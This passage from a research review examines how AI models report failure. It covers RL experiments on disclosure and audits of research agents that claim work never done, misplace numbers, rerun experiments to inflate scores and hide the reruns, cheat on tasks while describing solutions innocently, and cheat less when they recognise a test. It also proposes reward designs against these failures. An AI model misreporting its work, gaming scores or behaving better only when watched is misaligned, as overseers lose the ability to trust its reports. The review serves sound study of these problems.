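| OLMo 2 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Countdown | 8 | 17–100% | 30–62% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown, trained with PPO | 8 | 67–81% | 23–26% |

On the shortest-path task, the starting model admitted only 12% of its failures. In some runs it stopped admitting failures altogether, while in at least one it ended up admitting nearly all of them. Outcome rewards can therefore make a model admit failure more often, even though they do not reward admissions.

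The 32B model was instructed in the prompt how to report failure, rather than trained to do so, and its results suggest that the instability does not depend on that training. But solve rates also varied widely at 7B and 32B, so the runs at those sizes are weaker evidence that honesty is less stable than ability. Smaller tests, with only three runs each, found less variation in some models, including a version of Qwen distilled from a stronger reasoning model.

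When a model does not admit failure, it may say nothing or claim success. False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures in the 1.5B models and 2% to 59% in the 7B models. The same training recipe produced the 7B models at both extremes.

### Why identical recipes diverge

Very small numerical differences were enough to give runs with the same seed very different disclosure rates. Each training step used 32 answers, which the hardware can process all at once or in smaller batches before adding up the results. The split makes no mathematical difference, but computers round as they add, so it changes the last digits. Six ways of splitting the answers led to disclosure rates from 18.6% to 84.8%, while solve rates stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. When the researchers repeated one split on the same type of hardware, they got identical results all five times.

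These differences can grow because the model trains on its own answers. A change in the last digits may alter one word the model samples, so later training uses different text.

The runs can also diverge late in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of one run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the randomness in later answers. By step 300, disclosure ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%. This was the widest range in four such tests on admissions. The narrowest, in a test that branched at step 240, was 60.5% to 87.1%.

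A control experiment suggests that the problem also affects behaviour unrelated to failure. The researchers taught a model to write "Thanks for the question." in a random half of its answers, then trained it with the same kind of reward in 20 separate runs. Depending on the run, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of answers afterwards. In another version, a marker in each prompt determined whether the phrase should appear. At step 300, 19 of the 20 models still followed that rule perfectly, although following it did not affect the reward.

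Habits seem to last better when the training data ties them to a clear cue. Failure is a less reliable cue than a marker in the prompt, because the model has to detect that it has failed.

### Where an admission breaks down

To admit a failure, a model has to check its answer, reach a point where a report could begin, start the report and finish it. In Countdown, the models nearly always reached such a point (the median rate was 95%) but differed in what they did next.

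Feng and colleagues cut failed answers off at that point and let the models continue. With no added text, the models admitted failure in 76% of cases on average. Adding a paragraph break, which came before the report in the training examples, raised this to 83% and reduced the variation between runs. Adding a note that a verifier had found the answer incorrect did not clearly raise the rate further. In a related test, supplying the first two words of a report raised admissions by 14 points over the paragraph break alone.

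In this format, telling a model that it had failed helped less than starting the report for it. The test cannot show whether the models that didn't report their errors had noticed them, because an inserted verdict may affect a model differently from its own recognition of failure. In a separate grid puzzle, the difficulty came before reporting, as models rarely checked their grids properly until the researchers added examples of checking to the training data.

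### Blame on the words of an admission

Although the reward ignores admissions of failure, GRPO can discourage them by accident because it gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) traces this uniform credit to giving the reward only at the end of an answer and comparing it only with the group's average.

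The version of GRPO that Feng and colleagues used does not divide by the standard deviation. The credit for each failed answer is therefore minus the group's success rate:

credit for a failed answer = 0 − (successes / attempts)

If six of eight attempts succeed, every word of the two failed attempts receives a score of −0.75, including any admission of failure. If all eight fail, every word receives zero. Training therefore penalises admissions most on puzzles that the model usually solves.

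A failed answer receives the same penalty whether or not it admits the failure. But claims of success also appear in correct answers, where training reinforces their wording. Admissions of failure get almost no such reinforcement, since they appeared in only 1.5% of the 1.5B models' correct answers. In all 517 groups with both successes and failures that Feng and colleagues examined, the credit assigned in training worked against admissions.

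They then shielded the words of each admission from this blame. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding raised disclosure by 19 points on average, but larger follow-ups did not confirm the increase.

| Test of shielding | Pairs of runs | Average change in disclosure (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown pilot | 3 | +19.4 | 1.7 to 37.2 |
| Countdown | 15 | +5.2 | −11.5 to 21.8 |
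| Countdown | 20 | +4.5 | −5.8 to 14.9 |
| Shortest path | 20 | −0.6 | −20.8 to 19.7 |

The largest Countdown test rules out an average effect as big as the pilot's, but an effect of 10 points is still possible. Shielding did not reliably reduce the spread between runs. In another experiment, removing the blame for failure entirely left the spread in place and lowered the solve rate by about 6 points. Misplaced blame may therefore discourage admissions somewhat, but it does not explain why the runs differ so much.

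Rewarding parts of an answer separately would not necessarily protect admissions either. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, a method that finds the first wrong step in a failed answer, rewards the text before it and penalises the text after it. An honest admission usually comes at the end, so VPPO would penalise it along with the mistake.

### A drift penalty on failed answers

Feng and colleagues' remedy is a drift penalty that applies only to failed answers in the correct format. Correct answers can change freely, which leaves the model more room to learn the task. For each token in a failed answer, the penalty is

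τ × (e^d − d − 1), where d = ln(starting probability / current probability)

The penalty is zero when training has not changed the token's probability. The term in brackets is 0.31 if training has halved the probability (d = 0.69) and 0.19 if training has doubled it. The researchers set τ, the weight on the penalty, to 0.04 before they saw any results.

| Setting | Standard deviation of disclosure, without and with the penalty (points) | Average disclosure, without and with the penalty | Change in solve rate (points) |
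|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Countdown | 18.9 and 8.9 | 63% and 68% | −6.0 |
| 1.5B, shortest path | 35 and about 10 | No clear change | −8.3 |
| 7B, Countdown | 28.1 and 9.0 | 32% and 80% | +6.9 |

The penalty made disclosure much more consistent in all three settings, but it lowered the solve rate in both tests of the 1.5B model. Part of the gain in consistency came from slower learning. Without the penalty, the 1.5B Countdown models had reached a similar solve rate by step 150, when the standard deviation was 13.9 points. With the penalty, the standard deviation was about a third lower than that. Applying the penalty to all answers made disclosure about as consistent, but lowered the solve rate by another 2.4 points.

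The 7B result complicates the claim that outcome rewards make disclosure unstable without eroding it. Disclosure averaged 32% without the penalty and 80% with it, and the researchers conclude that the penalty mainly preserved the starting model's reporting. Ordinary outcome training therefore seems to have reduced disclosure in this model. With the penalty, false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%, and silent failures fell from 21% to 2%.

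Protecting only the end of a failed answer would reduce performance less, but it did not work at the strength tested. The researchers applied the penalty to the text after the last attempt, and separately to 16 tokens around the point where a report could begin. Neither version clearly reduced the spread, though each covered less than 5% of the tokens. Penalizing only the failed reasoning worked about as well as the full penalty and reduced performance about as much. This may explain the loss, since the model also has to change its reasoning to get better at the puzzles.

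A drift penalty preserves the starting model's habits, good or bad. If that model rarely admits failure, the penalty won't make admissions more common. Rewarding admissions directly can, but only while the model still produces some to reward. In the researchers' coding experiments, reward alone could not bring back accurate failure reports once they had disappeared.

Drift penalties can also weaken when they are most needed. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse models that lose points for wrong answers and may abstain. For the choice between answering and abstaining, the standard penalty's pull towards the starting model is

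τ × p(1 − p) × (L₀ − L), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the current chance of answering, and L₀ is L in the starting model. As p approaches zero, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than the gap between L₀ and L grows, so the pull weakens. If the starting model answers 88% of questions, the pull is about 0.50τ when the answer rate has fallen to 50%, and 0.07τ when it has fallen to 1%. Under some conditions, the model drifts towards refusing everything.

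Feng and colleagues used a different formula and did not penalise errors, so this result may not carry over to their setting. But they also found no clear reduction in spread when they introduced their penalty halfway through training, so it is probably safer to use the penalty from the start.

### How far the results reach

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading systems, on puzzles with exactly checkable answers. Most of the models had also learned a fixed style of failure report shortly before reward training. Commercial models train on many more tasks and often with several kinds of reward, some of which may favour honest reports. The experiments show that a model's honesty about failure can vary widely while its measured ability stays much the same, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial training.

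*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can abstain, gives a reason to distrust comparisons based on one run of each training recipe. It found larger differences between repeated runs of the same reward design than between two different designs. With three runs of each design, one measured effect changed sign from run to run.

Given the spread that Feng and colleagues found in the 1.5B Countdown models, a developer would need about 55 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in average disclosure at the usual 5% significance level. Adding the drift penalty to both recipes would reduce this to about 13 runs of each.

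## What AI agents report when their work fails or finds nothing

Feng and colleagues' models worked on puzzles that a program could check. AI agents now run whole research projects and write papers about them, and this work is much harder to check. When a project yields little, an agent can invent results, overstate the results it has, or conclude too early that there is nothing to find. Audits published in 2026 found many inaccurate and overstated reports, less clear evidence of invention, and some agents that reached a negative conclusion after weak tests. None of these audits traced the faults to preference training.

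### Papers that do not match the work

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed directions that nobody had published and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents received these conditions in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data. They had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times if they stopped before finishing.

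An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then read each paper alongside the agent's code and logs. It checked whether the report was honest and complete, and whether the work met the scientist's standard. Under strict grading, a paper had to meet every criterion. None of the 135 papers did, and 114 failed the honesty check.

| Model | Papers that passed the honesty check (of 15) | Papers that claimed work never done (of 15) | Average share of honesty criteria met |
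|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 88.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 9 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 12 | 57.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 11 | 54.4% |

A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, so the last column gives a better idea of how far each model fell short. It also suggests rapid improvement, since Opus 5.5 met far more of the criteria than Opus 5.

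The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the logs in 85, and claims of work never done in 68. It found only two papers in which the agent had typed results into the code and presented them as computed.

A false claim of completed work can begin as a mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script included the methods at only one setting. It then built a completion checker from the script's list, so the checker reported that all 41 runs had finished. The agent relied on that report in later reviews and never noticed that four planned experiments were missing. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects and found checks that were too lenient in 58 of them.

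### Misplaced or invented numbers

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of these papers back to the agents' files. After they excluded chosen settings and extraction errors, 211 reported results remained, and 53 of these did not have the right source. In 47 of the 53 cases, the number existed in the files but belonged to a different experiment, run or statistic. The other six had no source in the files. The sample included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already matched to a source. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

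The 81% is weaker evidence than it looks for the researchers' conclusion that agents mostly misplace real numbers. An agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When the researchers tested their checker by shifting reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. The checker would therefore usually count an invented number as a real one taken from the wrong source.

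Most of the wrong numbers seem to be mix-ups between related quantities. In one paper, a reported error of 0.045 was the standard deviation of a different run. Other papers gave the baseline's score as the new method's, or one run's result as the average of several. Only a few numbers matched something unrelated, such as a reported multiplier of 1.57 that appeared in the files only as a time in seconds.

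The analysis leaves out whole numbers, since most are counts or settings, so it does not cover some of the false claims that the AI judge found. Examples include a report of ten repeated runs when the logs showed nine, and one of 400 rounds of training when they showed 320. The labels also do not record whether an error made the agent's result look better, so they can't separate careless mistakes from self-serving ones.

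The number of papers that fail also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers with the same rubric, it passed 12 on honesty, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges scored OpenAI's agents highest, so GPT-6 Astra's high scores for them are unlikely to be due only to bias towards its own company's models.

AI judges also struggle to spot misplaced numbers. When the researchers showed Opus 5.5 each number in context, with the three closest matches from the agent's files, it accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. A developer who used such a judge to reward research reports would sometimes reward these errors. Outside readers often cannot check the numbers themselves. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random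 seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Small gains written up as successes

A report can mislead even if all its numbers are correctly sourced. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. For comparison, it used self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a technique people recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

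*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that did not come from the method itself. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. An accurate report would have described a small gain for Sol and no gain for Fable 5.

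Both models claimed more. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If scores vary normally around the same mean, the best of 5 runs will beat that mean by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the best of 20 by about 1.9, so a useless method can look like an improvement.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's left its reruns out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which is raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They leave open whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or incoherent.

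The write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail but omitted that these had little effect or came from existing work. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that was probably trained on the SDPO paper, scored highest by building on a partial copy of SDPO but did not mention SDPO.

Tracing each number to its source would not reveal these omissions, because the reported score came from a real run. A reader also needs to know how many other runs the agent made. The AI judge in *Into the Unknown* found selective reporting on only 5% of the criteria that covered it, but it may have missed cases that are hard to see in the finished paper.

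Cheating on a task can also hide failure, because a checker that doesn't detect the cheating records a success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. This finding is about how the model did its tasks, not how it described them.

The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers tentative evidence on how often models cheat and whether their descriptions of their work reveal it. On tasks built to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first the grader seemed to have flagged honest attempts by mistake, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded fine. But the numbers in those descriptions differed slightly from the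 ones in the code, in ways that changed what the solutions did, so anyone who read only the descriptions would have missed the cheating.

The model may also have behaved better because it recognised a test. In one task, it took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). If the result holds up, a model may look more honest in tests it can recognise than it is in ordinary use.

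### Negative conclusions reached too early

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found the opposite problem. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked people who wrote those papers to review the results. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was how to build a detector that uses the internal workings of a model for tabular data to warn when the model has become less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

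Both agents began with ambitious ideas and dropped them after small tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. It had aimed to show that traits would carry over to behaviour it had not trained, but an early test showed no such effect, so it dropped the claim. It then used much more computing power to repeat its negative finding on several models of different sizes.

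The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist.

Weak tests are a poor basis for such a claim. Suppose six ideas each have an independent 20% chance of working, which makes the chance that at least one works 74%. Suppose also that each test has a 5% chance of showing a benefit when there is none.

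| Chance that a test detects an idea that works | Chance that a given idea works after its test fails | Chance that at least one of the six works after all six tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 64% |
| 90% | 3% | 14% |

Six failures in strong tests make it likely that none of the ideas works, but weak tests would barely change the odds. Even strong tests would give little evidence about ideas the agent had not tried.

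Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, made a similar objection. He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tested do not work, but he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from this that no internal signal could work. The agent's negative finding was believable, but it covered only a few signals and could not support such a general claim. The agent's own AI reviewer had pointed out the same problem.

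The human reviewers rejected both papers. Nguyen gave the detector paper 1 out of 6, and David Africa gave the personality paper 2. These scores are not clear evidence of a null result penalty, because both reviewers also criticised the choice of data, the writing and the lack of new ideas. Africa saw little use in a method that did no better than an existing one in the paper's main result. The economists similarly rated null findings as less important. But there was no matching positive paper for comparison, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

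The reviews also show that honest caveats can make a report worse. Nguyen praised the detector paper's honesty but said it sometimes overstated its limitations. Africa found the personality paper so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. The caveats had built up during revision, because the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications instead of designing better experiments. It is reasonable to mark down such a paper for its hedging, which hides the finding.

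### Whether this counts as reward hacking

Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators what they expected. Seven of the 11 who answered predicted p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result) or cherry-picking, and four predicted that an agent would misreport an experiment or lie about it. The researchers found no significant reward hacking in the logs or code. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught each case before the final draft.

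Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues replied that they defined reward hacking as tricking the reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. The agents did not do that, since they gave up attractive claims in their papers and their AI reviewer never accepted a draft.

The definition names the behaviour but does not resolve the collaborators' worry that an agent unable to produce a good positive paper may settle for a negative one because it is the easiest paper left to write. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have encouraged this, as the agents had to produce a paper. However, each agent finished with more than half of its budget for model calls unspent, so they had not run out of money. The experiment does not show whether the agents were choosing the easiest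 paper to write or had misjudged the strength of their evidence.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the tests were again too weak, but the model recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In Epoch's test, the same model left its reruns out of the write-up. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch asked for a higher score, which reruns can produce, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy a reviewer. The two tests differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that a model's honesty in one setting does not reliably predict its honesty in another.

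Epoch's test also produced what looks like a false negative. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Since SDPO had worked for its inventors, the failures probably came from the implementation or the tests rather than the idea. In most research nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a mistake like this would be hard to spot.

Giving up can still be reasonable. Lee and colleagues found that in 34 of the 64 projects they examined, the agent recognised an unmet requirement but wrote up the shortfall, or carried on with a weaker solution, instead of fixing it. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol made substantial attempts to improve a method, then acknowledged that it missed its targets and wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues object to the decision to stop, not to the negative finding, which the agent reported honestly.

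### Fewer null hypotheses

These agents reached negative conclusions quickly, but models rarely hypothesise that an effect is absent. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but withheld the preprints' hypotheses. They used a classifier to find null hypotheses, meaning explicit claims of no relationship, no effect or no difference. Scientists proposed null hypotheses infrequently, and every model proposed them even less often. Even research systems that could search the web seldom proposed them.

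Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias as the simplest explanation. Scientists are more likely to publish positive findings, so null findings are rare in models' training text, and models propose hypotheses of no effect even more rarely. That could happen without any preference training. Raters who prefer positive ideas could add to the effect, but the study did not test this. Comparing the same models before and after preference training would be one way to do so.

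Null hypotheses also differ from null results. A model that seldom suggests that a drug has no effect might still report accurately that a trial found none.

### Fewer null claims in abstracts

Bao and colleagues also searched the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science, published between 2010 and 2025, for null claims. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained none. That share had been falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, perhaps because of reforms such as registering studies in advance. It then rose in both fields, more sharply in medicine, where papers involve AI more often.

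The researchers attribute the rise to language models. The timing fits, but comparing two fields before and after one date cannot rule out other changes in what researchers studied or published. Their measure of AI use counts only papers that present AI as a method or topic, so it misses researchers who use a chatbot just to write or edit. This omission matters most if chatbots caused the rise by removing null claims from abstracts.

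The researchers also simulated a field in which AI use suppresses null findings. Their measure of net knowledge was 0.47 with suppression and 0.76 without it. The simulation assumes that AI causes the suppression, so it illustrates the possible harm but is not evidence for that assumption.

Even if language models did cause the drop, preference training might not be responsible. Researchers might be using AI to choose questions that are likely to give positive results, or a chatbot might cut a null finding because abstracts in its training text rarely include one. To test the role of preference training directly, researchers could have a model shorten abstracts that report both positive and null findings, before and after preference training, and count how many of each kind the model keeps.

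## Collecting judgments that do not depend on the result

Developers can adjust a reward model's scores after raters have made their choices, but they can also change how they collect those choices. They can hide the finding from the judge, have the judge score a report's accuracy separately from success at the task, or label answers by what people decide after reading them. Labels based on readers' decisions have the best experimental support, though only for questions with known answers. Hiding the finding has worked well in scientific publishing, but nobody appears to have trained a model that way.

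### Accepting a study before its results exist

Some scientific journals publish Registered Reports, which they review in two stages. Researchers first submit their introduction and methods, before collecting data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the article whatever the result, provided the researchers carry out the study as described.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

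The 96% positive rate cannot reflect all the studies psychologists run. Even if every hypothesis were true and each study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% of results would be positive. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But researchers choose the format themselves and may prefer it for hypotheses they doubt, so some of the gap may come from that choice rather than the review process.

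Reviewers' dislike of null results probably explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose that 44% of all completed studies have positive results, and that a null result lowers the chance of publication by a quarter, as the economists in the null result penalty experiment expected. Positive results would then make up 51% of published papers. For that share to reach 96%, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely to appear as null ones. Researchers who leave null results unwritten, or who try several analyses until one gives a positive result, could account for much of the gap. An early promise of publication removes much of the incentive to do either, so the format may work mainly by changing what researchers do.

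Chopra and colleagues also concluded that their findings support review before the results are known. In AI research, *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that publishing venues do not require researchers to register experiments in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) urges venues to encourage or require preregistration, and to have reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested. Asking this would also have exposed the repeated runs that GPT-5.6 Sol left out of its write-up for Epoch AI.

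### Hiding an AI's finding

Developers could adapt this kind of review to AI reports. Suppose an agent has tested whether yesterday's change made a program slower. The judging could work as follows:

1. One rater reads the question, the method and the precision of the test, with a placeholder where the finding was.
2. That rater scores how well the test could answer the question.
3. A second judge sees the finding and the raw timings, and scores only whether the finding matches them.
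4. The developer multiplies the two scores to get the reward.

| What the agent did | Method score | Accuracy score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested carefully and correctly reported a slowdown below 1% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tested carefully and correctly reported a 5% slowdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tested carefully and reported a slowdown that the timings do not show | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Took three noisy timings and correctly called them inconclusive | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

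The scores are invented, but they illustrate how the scheme would treat null and positive results alike and give little credit for a weak test. The scheme would also have marked down the agent that rejected six ideas for a detector within 14 hours. The second judge still sees the finding but answers a narrower question. In EMBER, human judges who only had to compare an answer with a reference were not swayed by hedges.

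Hiding the finding completely may be difficult. An agent that finds a bug usually stops looking, so a reader could guess from a short search log that it found one. Rewriting reports in a standard format would remove some clues. *PaperClaw* (2026) describes a system that conceals which AI system wrote a paper by putting every paper into one template and removing names and repository addresses. The system leaves the findings in place.

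The scheme also gives a careful search that misses a bug the same reward as one that finds it. Developers who can check for the bug would therefore want to add an outcome reward, which brings back some of the pressure to claim success.

### Training on research plans

The closest published experiment rewarded research plans, which contain no findings. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a language model to extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of several thousand papers. They trained Qwen3-30B to write plans for these goals. A frozen copy of the same model graded each plan, using the criteria and a reference solution that the planner was not given. The reward was the share of criteria the plan met, minus a penalty if the plan ran over 750 words or broke the required format.

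Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and usually judged it sounder, but in most cases they found it less feasible. After about 120 training steps, the frozen grader's scores kept rising but a stronger model's scores stopped rising, as the plans filled up with superfluous detail. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100.

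The reward could not depend on how an experiment turned out, because nobody ran one. But the criteria came from finished papers and may favour whatever worked in them. For example, one goal was to improve the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. A hidden criterion required the plan to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions, presumably because the paper's own method did so. A plan with a different but equally good stopping rule could fail that criterion. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) recommends indexing null results to counter the wider shortage of published ones.

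The main objection to judging methods this way is the time it takes. Goel and colleagues allowed 45 minutes for each comparison, so 300 comparisons took 225 hours. At that rate, the roughly 40,000 judgments in MultiPref would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. AI judges are faster but less reliable. A panel of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts about which plan was better (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

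### Scoring the report separately from the task

A less radical change is to let the judge see the result but score the honesty of the report separately. The scoring criteria could start from developers' written guidance, such as the rules "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists from the 2025 version of the Model Spec. The tests that Guo and Wolfe describe cover the Spec's defaults on honesty. But such rules affect a model only if developers turn them into training examples or rewards.

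An overall quality score is a poor measure of honest reporting because it also reflects other qualities. The AI judge in *PaperClaw*, for example, gives each paper a single soundness mark that covers both the correctness of the method and the absence of overclaiming. A flawed study that is reported honestly could receive the same mark as a good study with exaggerated claims.

Other evaluations keep the two separate. *FARS* (2026) had 88 volunteer reviewers assess papers by an automated research system. Their review form included a separate integrity audit because they could not assume good faith as they would with human authors. In *DeepStress* (2026), an AI judge labels a search agent's answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, so admitting ignorance does not count as an error. A developer could reward each label differently. But the judge only compares the answer with an answer key, so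 it cannot assess whether the agent had good reason to be uncertain.

Developers can also ask the model for a report after the task and grade it separately. Feng and colleagues call this an explicitly rewarded reporting channel.

How well separate scores work depends on how often the judge catches false claims. Suppose success at the task earns 1 and an accurate report earns w. A model that has failed gets w if it admits the failure. If it claims success, the judge catches the lie with probability d and gives it nothing, or misses it and awards full marks for both. The false claim then earns (1 − d)(1 + w) on average, so admitting failure pays better only if

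w > (1 − d) / d

| Chance that the judge catches a false claim | Weight that the honesty score needs |
|---|---|
| 90% | more than 0.11 |
| 60% | more than 0.67 |
| 30% | more than 2.33 |

Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 60% of the misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed it. If a judge caught false claims at the same rate, the honesty score would need to be worth at least two-thirds as much as the task score.

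The problem is much easier when a reliable program decides whether the task succeeded. A false claim of success then earns nothing for the task and at most w, the weight on the report score, so any positive w favours honesty as long as the judge sometimes catches lies. Separate scores should therefore work better for code with good tests than for research, where the same judge may have to assess both the work and the report.

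For research, the main objection is that judges often cannot check the evidence. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites adversarial tests in which automated reviewers scored fabricated papers high enough for acceptance. It also cites an experiment in which rewording papers changed their scores even though the reported content stayed the same. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists another known bias, which is that AI judges may look only at whether the final result is correct and overlook errors in the reasoning. A judge with this bias could approve a bad test that happened to give the right verdict.

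Better instructions to the judge can help a little. Goel and colleagues found that their grader was too lenient until they told it to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it. But a judge can't detect plausible invented data without seeing the agent's files, whatever its instructions.

### Whether a listener believes the answer

Another approach is to have judges act on an answer instead of rating it. People's ratings can be a poor guide to what helps them. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and others in which the most useful form of decision support received the worst ratings.

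Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on whether a simulated listener believed their answers. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, answer each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. The same model then played a listener who had to accept or reject each reply. The researchers replaced the answer itself with a placeholder, so that the listener had to judge by the wording rather than its own knowledge. They ranked the replies to each question in this order:

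1. a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects
2. a right answer that the listener rejects
3. a wrong answer that the listener accepts

They turned these rankings into about 14,000 preference pairs and trained the model on them with DPO.

This order would give null results some protection even if the listener distrusted them. A correct report of no bug that the listener rejects ranks above a false report of a bug that the listener accepts, but below a false report that the listener rejects. The listener's distrust could therefore still count against correct null results.

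The researchers then tested the model on people. Five crowd workers accepted or rejected answers to 100 questions, and the analysis left out questions the workers already knew the answer to.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Other replies that people accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. Because there were only five workers, it is uncertain how large the gain would be for other readers.

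The model also learned to abstain, although none of the training replies did so. On a larger set of trivia questions, abstentions rose from under 1% to 25%, mostly on questions where the original model was less accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 39%, which suggests that including the listener's reaction helped.

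The model's confidence sometimes became grating. When the researchers asked in what month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December, with a stated confidence of 100% and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this off-putting. They also note that some users would rather risk a wrong answer than lose a right one, the opposite of the priority the researchers chose.

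### How well a reader can forecast

Accepting or rejecting an answer is a crude choice when the evidence is inconclusive. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used forecasts instead. Their model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is

ln(probability that the reader gave to the correct answer)

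The reward uses a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. If the evidence gives a drug a 60% chance of working, a paragraph gets the highest expected reward by leading the reader to a probability of 60%.

| Reader's probability that the drug works | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 99% | −1.85 |
| 60% | −0.67 |
| 50% | −0.69 |

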